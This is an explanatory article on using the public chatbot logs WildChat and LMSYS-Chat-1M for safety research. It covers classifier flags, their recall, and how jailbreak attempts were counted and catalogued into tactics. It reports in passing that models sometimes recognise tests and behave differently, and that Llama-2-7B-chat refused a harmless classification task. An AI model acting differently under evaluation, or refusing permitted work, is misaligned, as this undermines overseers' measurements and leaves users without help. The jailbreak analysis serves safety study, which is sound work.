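# Mining public chatbot logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for safety data

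## What the public chat logs are and how they were collected

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. Each holds about a million conversations, the oldest from April 2023. AI safety researchers value them because they show what people ask a chatbot when nobody has assigned them a task, including harmful requests and determined attempts to get around refusals.

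A chat log is the stored text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with data such as the time, the model and the user's country. Each turn in the conversation consists of a user message and the chatbot's reply, and "user turn" and "chatbot turn" refer to one side of it. Much safety research uses researcher-written prompts instead, which a researcher, a hired worker or a model acting for them writes to test or train a chatbot. These prompts can cover dangers too rare to appear in a log, but only those that somebody thought of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

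Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse and which to answer. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to produce what it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak tactic is a recurring technique used in jailbreaks, and a single prompt may combine several. To find such material among a million conversations, researchers rely on moderation classifiers, which are models that label text as belonging to a category of unwanted content, such as hate or violence. Flagged text is text that a classifier has marked as unwanted, whether or not it is harmful. A classifier may flag a battle scene in a novel and miss a politely worded request for something dangerous. WildChat calls flagged conversations "toxic", but they are not necessarily harmful either.

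### Why such logs are rare

The companies that run popular chatbots have far more chat logs than any university, but they keep them private. Outsiders see this production data (a company's own record of users' conversations with its deployed product) only as totals and percentages, if at all. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and published only aggregate rates. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed some 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through more than 800,000 conversations. They could not release that data, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat, for which they could publish their code and labels.

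Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, attribute companies' secrecy about chat logs to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. They also name two obstacles to collecting logs independently. Most institutions cannot afford to run a public chatbot, and a group that hosts free, open models has to draw users away from better commercial chatbots. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of WildChat, researchers built their own collections because companies know more about users than they disclose.

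For both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, researchers gave users free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish what the users typed.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, collected the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations on their own website between April and August 2023. The site began as a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. It also hosted Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. Visitors could talk to one model, put the same question to two anonymous models that the site picked at random, or choose the two models to compare. The site was free and did not require registration. The group regularly published a leaderboard of the models, partly to keep people coming back.

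Over the five months, the site served 25 models, some open and some commercial, on dozens of Nvidia A100 processors. The published million conversations are a selection from a larger set and came from 210,479 IP addresses, the network addresses from which devices connect. People can share an address or use several, so this number is only a rough guide to how many took part.

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models, but about half of its conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, the default on the website. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. This imbalance matters a lot for safety work because Vicuna had no safety training, so users who asked it for something harmful often didn't have to get around a refusal. The chatbot turns are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial product would have replied. Zheng and colleagues respond that the user turns are valuable without the replies,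 since anyone can feed them to another model and generate new ones.

### WildChat

For *WildChat*, by contrast, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered only commercial models. The team, mostly from Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI, set up two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small web applications. One sent users' messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API. Here too, users didn't need an account. The first release covers 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

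The team suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons. GPT-4 models account for only about 24% of the conversations, although they drew more traffic than GPT-3.5 from January 2024 onward.

WildChat's users chatted through a free service rather than OpenAI's own app, so it is slightly inaccurate to call the collection ChatGPT logs, as people often do. The Allen Institute (Ai2) notes on its page about the collection that GPT-4 sometimes introduces itself in the logs as GPT-3, whereas in ChatGPT's web interface it names its version correctly. Ai2 guesses that the web interface supplies hidden instructions that the free service lacked. If so, WildChat's replies come from the same models as ChatGPT's but under somewhat different conditions, and a refusal rate measured in one may not apply to the other.

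### From separate requests to a record

WildChat's conversations had to be assembled from a log of individual requests to the model. Each time a user submitted a message, the service sent the model the whole conversation so far plus the new message, then logged that request with the reply. A three-turn conversation therefore left three entries, each later one repeating the one before it and adding a turn. The team collected 2,713,695 entries in total.

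To join the entries into conversations, Zhao and colleagues looked for pairs in which the history in one entry matched the text of the other. They also checked that the IP addresses and request headers matched. Request headers are details that a browser sends with every request, such as its version and the user's preferred languages. They depend on the device and rarely changed. Some IP addresses changed mid-conversation, probably because the connection had dropped, so the team relaxed the IP condition where necessary.

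The matching produced 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 of them for WildBench, a test of how well models handle difficult requests from real users, and released the remaining 1,039,785. The paper also gives a total of 1,009,245 at one point, but the larger figure matches the subtraction. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

A WildChat record holds the full text of the conversation, along with the time, the model, the language, the user's country and state, the request headers and a hashed IP address. Hashing replaces the address with a code that hides it, but the same address always yields the same code, so a researcher can still group conversations that probably came from one person. Each record also carries moderation results and a mark where software has removed personal data (information that identifies a person or can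 be linked to one). Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *WildVis*, a search tool that uses these fields. Their example search finds conversations from Florida that contain the word "election" and have more than two turns.

Each LMSYS-Chat-1M record holds an identifier, the name of the model, the text, a language tag and the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier for each message. The records have no timestamp or location, and nothing links conversations by the same user. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) chose WildChat for *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* because they wanted to see how people's habits with a chatbot form over weeks and months.

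Zhao and colleagues measured both collections by the same method, so their numbers are the best for comparing them. They give length in tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of one.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users (by IP address) | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.02 | 2.54 |
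| Average user message | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Average chatbot reply | 216 tokens | 441 tokens |
| Languages | 65 | 68 |
| Turns in English | 78% | 53% |
| Metadata | Model, language, moderation output | The same, plus time, country and state, hashed IP address, request headers |

Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, more than twice the number in the table, largely because Zhao and colleagues count a language only if it appears in more than 100 user messages. The average WildChat message is four times as long as the average LMSYS message, partly because a minority of WildChat messages are extremely long. The standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, over five times the average of 296, so the typical message is probably much shorter than the average.

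The two collections also cover different subjects. Deng and colleagues plotted a sample of each on a map that places similar conversations close together. WildChat had more creative writing and an isolated cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had isolated clusters about chemistry. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed groups of near-identical messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and suspected that scripts had submitted them in bulk.

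### WildChat-4.8M

Zhao and colleagues kept their service running after the first release, and the extended collection, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in the full version, with 7,847,456 turns and about 2.6 million users, counted by IP address. Conversations average 1.7 turns, well below the average in the first release.

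There is also a non-toxic version that omits the flagged conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, give its size as 3,199,860 conversations, so the filtering removed about 1.54 million, nearly a third of the full version. The equivalent filtering of the first release removed about a fifth. Anyone looking for harmful requests needs the full version, because the filtering removes most such requests.

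The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini together account for 90% of the non-toxic version. That can hardly be right for the whole version, because the paper also finds that roughly a quarter of the version's distinct conversations appear in the first release, which predates both models. The 90% makes sense as a share of the newer conversations.

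Much of what the larger collection adds is not ordinary conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of traffic late in the period, which they traced to large numbers of messages built on identical templates, for tasks such as translation. Someone had apparently connected the free chatbot to a program. Hicke and Tomlinson restricted their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 transcripts, all from after March 2025, come from a single automated agent that took part in a group chat for an online game.

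*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* offers a way to gauge the effect. The study took the English conversations added to the non-toxic version since the first release, just over a million after deduplication, and discarded any whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This left 247,830 conversations. The same filter, applied to the first release, left 301,396 of 474,405. By this measure, the later collection added fewer varied English conversations than the first release already had, despite its size.

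The filter suits that study, which needed examples of how people naturally talk to a chatbot, but it may be a poor fit for safety research. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts circulating online, so a rule against repetition would remove much of the material a safety researcher is looking for.

The extended release includes the richer metadata, the moderation labels and the marks for removed personal data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses 37,845 conversations identified by the country field alone. The release lacks recent models, ending just before the GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues could study GPT-5 conversations only because they work at OpenAI.

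### What safety researchers do with the logs

The most direct use of the logs is to search them for harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, to learn what people try and how often. The users are not a representative sample of the public, which limits how well these counts generalize.

Researchers also use the logs to build classifiers and safety tests. Zheng and colleagues trained a moderation classifier on flagged messages from their collection, and assembled a small safety test from 50 conversations in which users had attempted a jailbreak. In such work, the logs replace or supplement prompts written by researchers.

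The newest use is replay, which means giving a new model the earlier part of a logged conversation and studying its reply. The age of the logs matters less here because the new model's reply replaces the old chatbot's final one. Williams and colleagues developed the method on ChatGPT production data to estimate, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave afterward. They then tried it with WildChat, which is all that most outsiders could use, and found the predictions weaker but still informative.

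## Finding harmful requests among a million conversations

The search for harmful requests begins with a moderation classifier, which scores each message in several categories. Software then compares each score with a threshold. The makers of both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M used OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) explains that this API flags a text when at least one category crosses its threshold.

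Zheng and colleagues count an LMSYS conversation as unsafe if the API flagged any message in it. Zhao and colleagues used two classifiers for WildChat and flagged a conversation if either one flagged any turn. Long conversations have more chances to contain a flagged message, so the share of flagged conversations is usually higher than the share of flagged messages. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same unit.

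The API also judges each message alone. If a user asks for a violent story and then types "continue", the second message looks harmless.

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 40 messages, of which 30 are harmful. Its precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). Lowering the threshold for flagging a message usually raises recall and reduces precision.

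Precision is fairly easy to measure, because a researcher only has to read a sample of the flagged messages. Measuring recall takes far more reading, because the missed messages are scattered among a much larger number of harmless ones. Researchers therefore know much more about the quality of the flags in these logs than about what the classifiers missed.

### How much of WildChat the classifiers flagged

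Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on WildChat. It is a free model that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and similar qualities. They set a low threshold of 0.1.

| Share flagged in WildChat | Detoxify | Moderation API | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

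The released collection has 2,639,415 turns, so the "either" figure is roughly 276,000 user messages flagged by at least one classifier. Both classifiers flagged only about a third of these. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and found most were true positives, though they give no counts. They concluded that using several classifiers improves recall.

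The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the share of user turns that are toxic. Zhao and colleagues do not make this estimate, but it uses their percentages. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate a fish population by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Detoxify flagged 62% of the user turns that the API flagged (3.73 / 6.05). If it also flagged 62% of all toxic user turns, then its 8.12% is 62% of the total, and the true rate is 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13%.

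This calculation wrongly assumes that the two classifiers miss things independently and that every flag is correct. Both classifiers easily catch openly obscene text and often miss politely worded requests for something hateful, so they overlap more than independent classifiers would. This makes their recall look better than it is and the 13% too low. False positives make the 13% too high, because they add to each classifier's total but seldom to the overlap.

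If half of the turns that only one classifier flagged were false positives, which is about the most that "most were true positives" allows, the estimate falls to about 8%. No similar limit on false negatives can be calculated from the published figures, because they don't show how many harmful turns both classifiers missed.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the flags by month. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns. After June, the chatbot share dropped sharply and fell below the user share. The team attributes this mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update. The yearly average for chatbot turns thus combines models that behaved rather differently.

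WildChat has more flagged text than comparable collections. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its anonymity attracted people who wanted explicit content. When they ran the API on 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 3.08% of user turns and 4.12% of chatbot turns. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports a similar rate, 3.65% of about 1.5 million English user turns, based on the flags that come with the collection.

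*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two classifiers to 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public through share links. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and the API 2.9%. People choose which conversations to share and presumably leave out most of the embarrassing ones, so these rates may be too low for ordinary use of those products. As on WildChat, Detoxify flagged more user turns than the API did, while the API flagged more chatbot turns. One possible reason is that Detoxify's categories lean towards insults and obscenities, which a chatbot rarely produces even when it writes a sex scene.

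### Mostly sexual content

The API labeled 88.51% of the flagged user turns in WildChat as sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the collection, including 33,968 for sexual content. A conversation can fall into several categories, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Flagged LMSYS conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
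| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The WildChat paper's appendix has a separate breakdown that does not match the 88.51%. It lists sexual content at 5.93%, violence at 0.79%, harassment at 0.70%, hate at 0.14% and self-harm at 0.05%. If these are shares of user turns, sexual content accounts for 98% of the 6.05% that the API flagged. The appendix does not specify the denominator, which may instead be something else, such as all turns, but sexual content is by far the largest category either way.

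The logs contain plenty of material for studying sexual content, but much less for graver harms. Only 863 LMSYS conversations have a self-harm flag, and WildChat's 0.05% would be about 1,300 user turns. Some of these will be false positives, and many may be copies, because nobody removed repeated messages from either collection.

The self-harm flags may also be biased towards the most explicit cases. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares how well moderation services and newer language models grade suicide risk in text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On suicidal thoughts without any action, OpenAI's service scored only 0.154 and the best language model scored 0.324. On suicide attempts, the moderation services scored above 0.7, higher than the language models, but they also labelled too many other texts as attempts. If the older classifier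 behaved similarly on the chat logs, searching for its self-harm flags would miss many people who wrote about suicidal thoughts indirectly.

The five categories describe what a text contains, so they miss some answers that can do a lot of damage. Under the definitions Zheng and colleagues used, violence is content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A request for malware doesn't fit this definition or any of the other four. Later datasets use broader lists. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reproduces the list for WildGuardMix, a dataset for training moderation models, and it includes cyberattacks, fraud, private information and misinformation. The flags in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M give almost no help in finding requests of these kinds, so researchers have to search by topic or label the messages again.

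### ToxicChat and classifiers trained on social media

Measuring recall properly requires reading messages whether or not a classifier flagged them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, came close to doing this for the website that produced LMSYS-Chat-1M. They randomly sampled the first messages that users sent to the Vicuna demonstration between 30 March and 12 April 2023, then removed messages of fewer than three words and the few that were not in English.

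Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves. On a trial set of 720 messages, they agreed 96% of the time and marked 7.22% as toxic. Most of the messages were plainly harmless, so high agreement was easy to reach. Even two people who each marked 7% of the messages at random would agree about 87% of the time.

To save work, the team used the Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, to set aside messages that were very unlikely to be toxic. In the trial, this rule would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages. It removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. The researchers labelled the other 2,931 by hand, then labelled another 2,756. Two people reviewed each of these messages and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4 then checked the messages marked as harmless for anything they had missed.

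ToxicChat contains 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic, about twice the share of LMSYS user turns that the Moderation API flagged. Part of the gap arises because Lin and colleagues count jailbreak attempts as toxic (1.75% of the messages) and the API has no category for them. Most of the rest probably comes from the API's low recall, as the team's tests of existing classifiers suggest.

Lin and colleagues tested four of these without modifying them. They also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on several older toxicity datasets in turn, and finally on half of ToxicChat. The scores come from hand-labelled messages in the other half.

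| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech from Twitter | 22.6% | 15.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

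The two commercial services were usually right when they flagged a message, but neither caught much more than one in ten toxic messages. HateBERT found most of the toxic messages, but only about one in sixteen of its flags was correct.

Lin and colleagues blame the difference between social media and chatbots. People mostly post opinions on social media, so an insult appears in the text itself. They give chatbots questions and instructions, and can ask for something vile in friendly language. The results for the older datasets support this explanation. Of these, ConvAbuse, which comes from conversations with earlier chatbots, helped RoBERTa most. Training on it gave an F1 score of 51.6%, compared with 18.6% for the Twitter dataset.

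The model trained on ToxicChat scored 72.1%. Besides training on the same type of text it was tested on, it could also learn the labellers' particular standards, because the same people had labelled its training and test messages, all from the same two weeks. Adding the chatbot's reply made almost no difference (72.6%). This surprised the team, since a refusal seems to strongly suggest that a request was harmful, but the chatbot, Vicuna, had no safety training and often didn't refuse.

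The chatbot's reply matters more when the question is whether any harm resulted. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines cases in which a ToxicChat label flipped under a different safety policy. One common cause was a jailbreak attempt that the chatbot had refused. The original label marks the user's intent, but the same exchange is safe under a policy based on the reply. Some records also had an empty reply, which must be classified as safe under such a policy. *CourtGuard* attributes most of the flips to this difference in aims and to noisy data, and few to annotator mistakes. Anyone testing a new classifier on ToxicChat should therefore first check that it is meant to judge requests.

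### What the Moderation API missed in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues came to the same view of the API's recall by reading LMSYS conversations that it had not flagged, many of which looked harmful to them. They turned some of these into a test of 110 messages that version 005 of the API had missed, which they labeled by hand. The test has about 20 messages for each of the five categories. It also includes 25 harmless messages, though the team's description doesn't make clear whether these are among the 110.

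The team also trained its own moderation model, Vicuna-moderator-7B, starting from the smallest version of Vicuna. They took the top 1,000 messages that the API had flagged in each of the five categories and added 1,000 ordinary messages chosen at random. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of why each message did or didn't belong to a category. The new model learned to write such explanations, whereas a conventional classifier only outputs scores. For variety, the team added 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared.

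Each language model classified the test messages using written definitions of the categories. The F1 scores below are pooled over all categories, first with one example in the instructions and then with none.

| Model | One example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-moderator-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B, before the extra training | 0.50 | 0.35 |
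| Claude 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Moderation API, version 006 | – | 0.36 |

Llama-2-7B-chat scored close to zero because it refused almost every task, apparently treating the request to classify harmful text as itself harmful. Claude 2 also refused some tasks.

The test was biased against the API because its toxic messages were ones that version 005 had missed, and version 006 probably had many of the same weaknesses. The team also picked the messages by hand, so the scores don't measure how often the API missed harmful messages in the whole collection. The test used too few messages for the difference between 0.69 and 0.70 to be meaningful.

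A small model trained mostly on messages the API had flagged could detect harmful messages the API had missed. GPT-4's explanations probably helped, since they gave the model reasons it could apply to new wording.

All these scores, like those from ToxicChat, are for classifiers from 2023, so they are too old to guide the choice of a moderation model today. They still matter for the logs because classifiers from that period produced the flags included in LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first release of WildChat.

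### Relabelling the logs with newer models

Researchers have since re-examined both collections with much stronger language models. The results suggest that the original flags were too broad for some purposes and missed a lot for others.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* used OpenAI's o4-mini to label WildChat's 573,453 English conversations. The model was given up to the first three exchanges of each conversation and classified whether the user was asking for fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material. Labelling took several days and cost almost $1,000. The model marked 57,724 conversations (10%) as explicit, while 94,870 (17%) have WildChat's original toxic flag.

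The 10% is probably a little low. On 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's explicit label had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.69. Multiplying the model's count by the precision and dividing by the recall gives about 70,000 conversations, or 12%. The researchers do not make this correction. The corrected figure still leaves out conversations that became explicit only after the third exchange. It also leaves out any explicit conversations among those that the researchers set aside before running the model, because a word list marked them as unlikely to be fiction.

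The drop from 17% to 10% does not mean that the rest of the original flags were wrong, because the two labels measure different things. Insults and violence count as toxic without being explicit. For safety research, the more useful result is that 67,744 of the 94,870 flagged conversations, or 71%, involve fiction. Some of these may use a story as cover for a request that the chatbot would otherwise refuse. But most people who asked for a story probably just wanted a story, so a researcher who treats every flagged conversation as attempted misuse will badly overstate how common misuse is. Excluding fiction leaves about 27,000 flagged English conversations.

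Zeng and colleagues examined the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M to find out how often users mistreat the chatbot itself. They compared the API's harassment and hate flags with a list of word patterns for insults, threats, jailbreak attempts and other kinds of pressure. Only about 10% of the 31,755 user turns that matched the word patterns also had a harassment or hate flag.

They then had Claude Opus 4.8 read 223 turns that had a harassment or hate flag but matched none of the word patterns. Claude judged that only 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot. In most of the others, the user wanted the chatbot to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. One of the researchers relabelled 22 of these turns without seeing Claude's answers and agreed with Claude on all of them. The flagged text was often objectionable, but "harassment" is a misleading name for what the users were doing.

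Together, the word patterns and the harassment and hate flags marked 3.00% of user turns. After correcting for false positives, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of user turns contained mistreatment of the chatbot.

Their correction covers only turns that at least one method had flagged. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither method had flagged and found 4 that should have been (13.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). If even the low end of this range held across the whole collection, the missed turns would outnumber those flagged by the word patterns and all of the API's categories combined, but 29 turns are far too few to estimate how many were missed.

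## Picking out and cataloguing jailbreak attempts

Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M labels jailbreaks, and moderation flags depend on the words in a message rather than what the user is trying to do. Someone who bluntly asks for an explicit story may trigger a flag without trying to evade anything, while an elaborate jailbreak may contain little that a classifier would flag. Lin and colleagues noticed such jailbreaks in their first round of labelling for ToxicChat and added a separate label for them.

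Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, asked four researchers what makes jailbreaks hard to find in large chat logs. The four named the volume of conversations, attempts that unfold over several turns, the variety of tactics, and the lack of a clear boundary between a jailbreak and a normal conversation. Jin and colleagues' software selects conversations with flagged replies, groups similar ones on a map, and shows how closely each user message resembles 666 known jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from public social platforms. It leaves the final decision to a person.

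### Copied prompts

Copies of known jailbreaks are the easiest attempts to find. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most common ones in WildChat and counted 9,845 occurrences. At most 1,297 of WildChat's 204,736 IP addresses (0.6%) used any of the seven. This is an upper bound because it adds up the address counts for each prompt, and some addresses may have used more than one. Those addresses sent at least 7.6 copies each on average. One prompt appears 3,903 times from 211 addresses.

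The total of 9,845 thus mostly reflects repeated attempts by a small group. A researcher can count occurrences to measure how often a chatbot receives jailbreak attempts, but should count addresses to estimate how many people make them. The 0.6% figure leaves out everyone who wrote their own prompt or copied a less popular one, so it is not the share of users who attempt jailbreaks.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, give a reason to expect so much repetition. They distinguish jailbreaks written for a single request from general-purpose ones, which a user can combine with any harmful request, and believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are general-purpose. These are worth sharing and reusing, and users probably paste them in again whenever they start a new conversation.

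Zhao and colleagues see the exact copies as evidence that social media encourages jailbreaking. Some websites also made prompts easy to copy. JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, let people upload prompts and vote on them, and listed the most popular first. A few people could therefore have written the prompts used in thousands of the logged attempts, and a sudden rise in attempts might only mean that a new prompt had spread.

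Researchers can collect popular jailbreak prompts from websites where people share them, without using chat logs. The logs show how often people used those prompts and what the chatbot replied. They may also contain jailbreaks that people kept to themselves, which Jin and colleagues most wanted to find. Searching the logs for copies of public prompts will miss these private jailbreaks unless they resemble a public one.

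Repetition also makes other rare behaviour harder to study. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) examined when models choose to end a conversation if given the option. Its searches of WildChat and ShareGPT found hundreds of cases on a few narrow themes, including hypnosis. With those cases excluded, too few relevant conversations remained to compare many models, so the researchers built a synthetic test.

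### Attempts and "successes" by model

Zheng and colleagues used flags from a moderation API to count jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They call a conversation an "attempt" if the API flagged any user message in it, and a "success" if the API flagged any reply. The last column below shows successes divided by attempts.

| Model | Conversations | "Attempts" | "Successes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
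| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6% |

The ratios are not a fair comparison of how easily each model can be jailbroken. Vicuna and Alpaca had no safety training, so most of the "attempts" on them were probably ordinary requests for sexual or offensive text. An attempt on GPT-4 is more likely to be a real jailbreak, though many people must have asked it directly for the same things.

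"Success" is defined just as loosely. A harmless reply can count as a success if it is flagged, and a reply containing working malware would count as a failure. The flagged reply also doesn't have to be an answer to the flagged message. The API's low recall affects the counts in both columns, perhaps more for some models than others, since models phrase things differently.

The users and their prompts also differed between models. On Vicuna-33B, 23% of conversations count as attempts, compared with 3% on Vicuna-13B, the website's default. The two models are from the same family, so the gap probably comes from the people using them. Some may have chosen the larger model for explicit stories, as 6,279 of its 6,721 successful jailbreaks were flagged as sexual. One person with a script could also have produced many of them, since Zheng and colleagues kept duplicates in the table.

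Part of the website assigned models at random, which would allow a fairer comparison. But the published records don't include which part of the site each conversation came from, so outsiders can't separate conversations with randomly assigned models from those where users chose the model.

Zheng and colleagues also gave several models the same 50 jailbreak prompts from the logs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both produced flagged replies to 34% of them, although their ratios in the table are 54% and 30%. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on 34% is about 13 percentage points. The difference between models with and without safety training is less likely to be due to chance. Alpaca-13B gave flagged replies to 74% of the prompts and a later version of Vicuna-13B to 66%, compared with 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat.

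*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) applies a similar definition to 2.2 million conversations, about 90% of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It counts a jailbreak as successful if the user's text and the chatbot's reply both score above 0.5 for toxicity (36,288 conversations), and as unsuccessful if only the user's text does (73,941). All other conversations are classed as "normal", including any in which a politely worded jailbreak draws a toxic reply.

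Creo and colleagues compared these groups on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a language model, and found negligible differences on nearly all of them. They conclude that there is a practical limit to how sophisticated users' jailbreaks become. Their definition of a jailbreak makes this hard to accept. If most of the supposed jailbreaks are plain requests for sexual or offensive text, the result mainly shows that such requests are about as complex as other messages.

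### How WildTeaming built its catalogue

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a project led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, aimed to list the jailbreak tactics in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The team reduced the logs to a manageable number of prompts, labelled a few by hand and had GPT-4 label the rest. They later used the list to create WildJailbreak, a dataset for safety training.

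They began with single-turn conversations in which the Moderation API had flagged either the user message or the reply. Including flagged replies brought in some requests that the API had not flagged, but only when the chatbot had complied and the API had flagged its reply. This method would usually miss a jailbreak if the API didn't flag the request and the chatbot refused it.

Restricting the search to single-turn conversations excluded about 41% of WildChat, including every conversation in which a user reworded a request after a refusal or worked up to one gradually. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which catalogues whole conversations from an organised jailbreaking challenge, gives some idea of what was lost. Among conversations that used only one tactic, an "incremental" category was the third most common, with 36 uses, and tied for the most successes, with 12. However, the participants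 were given set tasks, so ordinary users may not favour the same tactics.

Next, the team tried to remove harmful requests that users had not tried to disguise. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the prompt if the safety classifier Llama Guard judged the new reply harmful. They reasoned that such a model would refuse a plain harmful request but comply with a jailbreak. The filter left 16,850 prompts according to the paper's text, or 16,854 according to its table.

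The paper's safety tests suggest that this filter made many mistakes in both directions. A 7B model trained on Tulu 2's standard data complied with 21% of plainly worded harmful requests and resisted about half of a set of human-written jailbreaks. A filter using a similar model would therefore let through many plain requests and discard many real jailbreaks, including those that had worked on GPT-4 but failed on Tulu2-7B. It would also discard any jailbreak whose harmful reply Llama Guard missed.

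The team then read about 200 of the remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics. Some of these, such as politeness or instructions about style, also appear in ordinary messages. A person may use them to get around a refusal or just to get a certain kind of answer, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

GPT-4 labelled the rest. For each prompt, it first wrote a plain version of the underlying request, then listed the tactics that turned this version into the original. It could use the 35 existing tactics or define new ones, and had to quote the relevant passage and explain its choice. This produced 105,438 tactic instances, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

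GPT-4's instructions stated that every prompt it received was a jailbreak, so when an ordinary request for an explicit story passed the filter, GPT-4 probably labelled its plot and style as tactics. The paper's account of this stage doesn't report how often GPT-4's labels agreed with a person's, so the number of spurious tactics is unknown.

Finally, the team grouped tactics by the similarity of their definitions, because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same tactic. An embedding model turned each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software grouped the definitions using a similarity threshold of 0.75. This produced 5,688 clusters, with an average of about 19 instances each. A looser threshold would have produced fewer clusters, so 5,688 is not an absolute count of distinct tactics.

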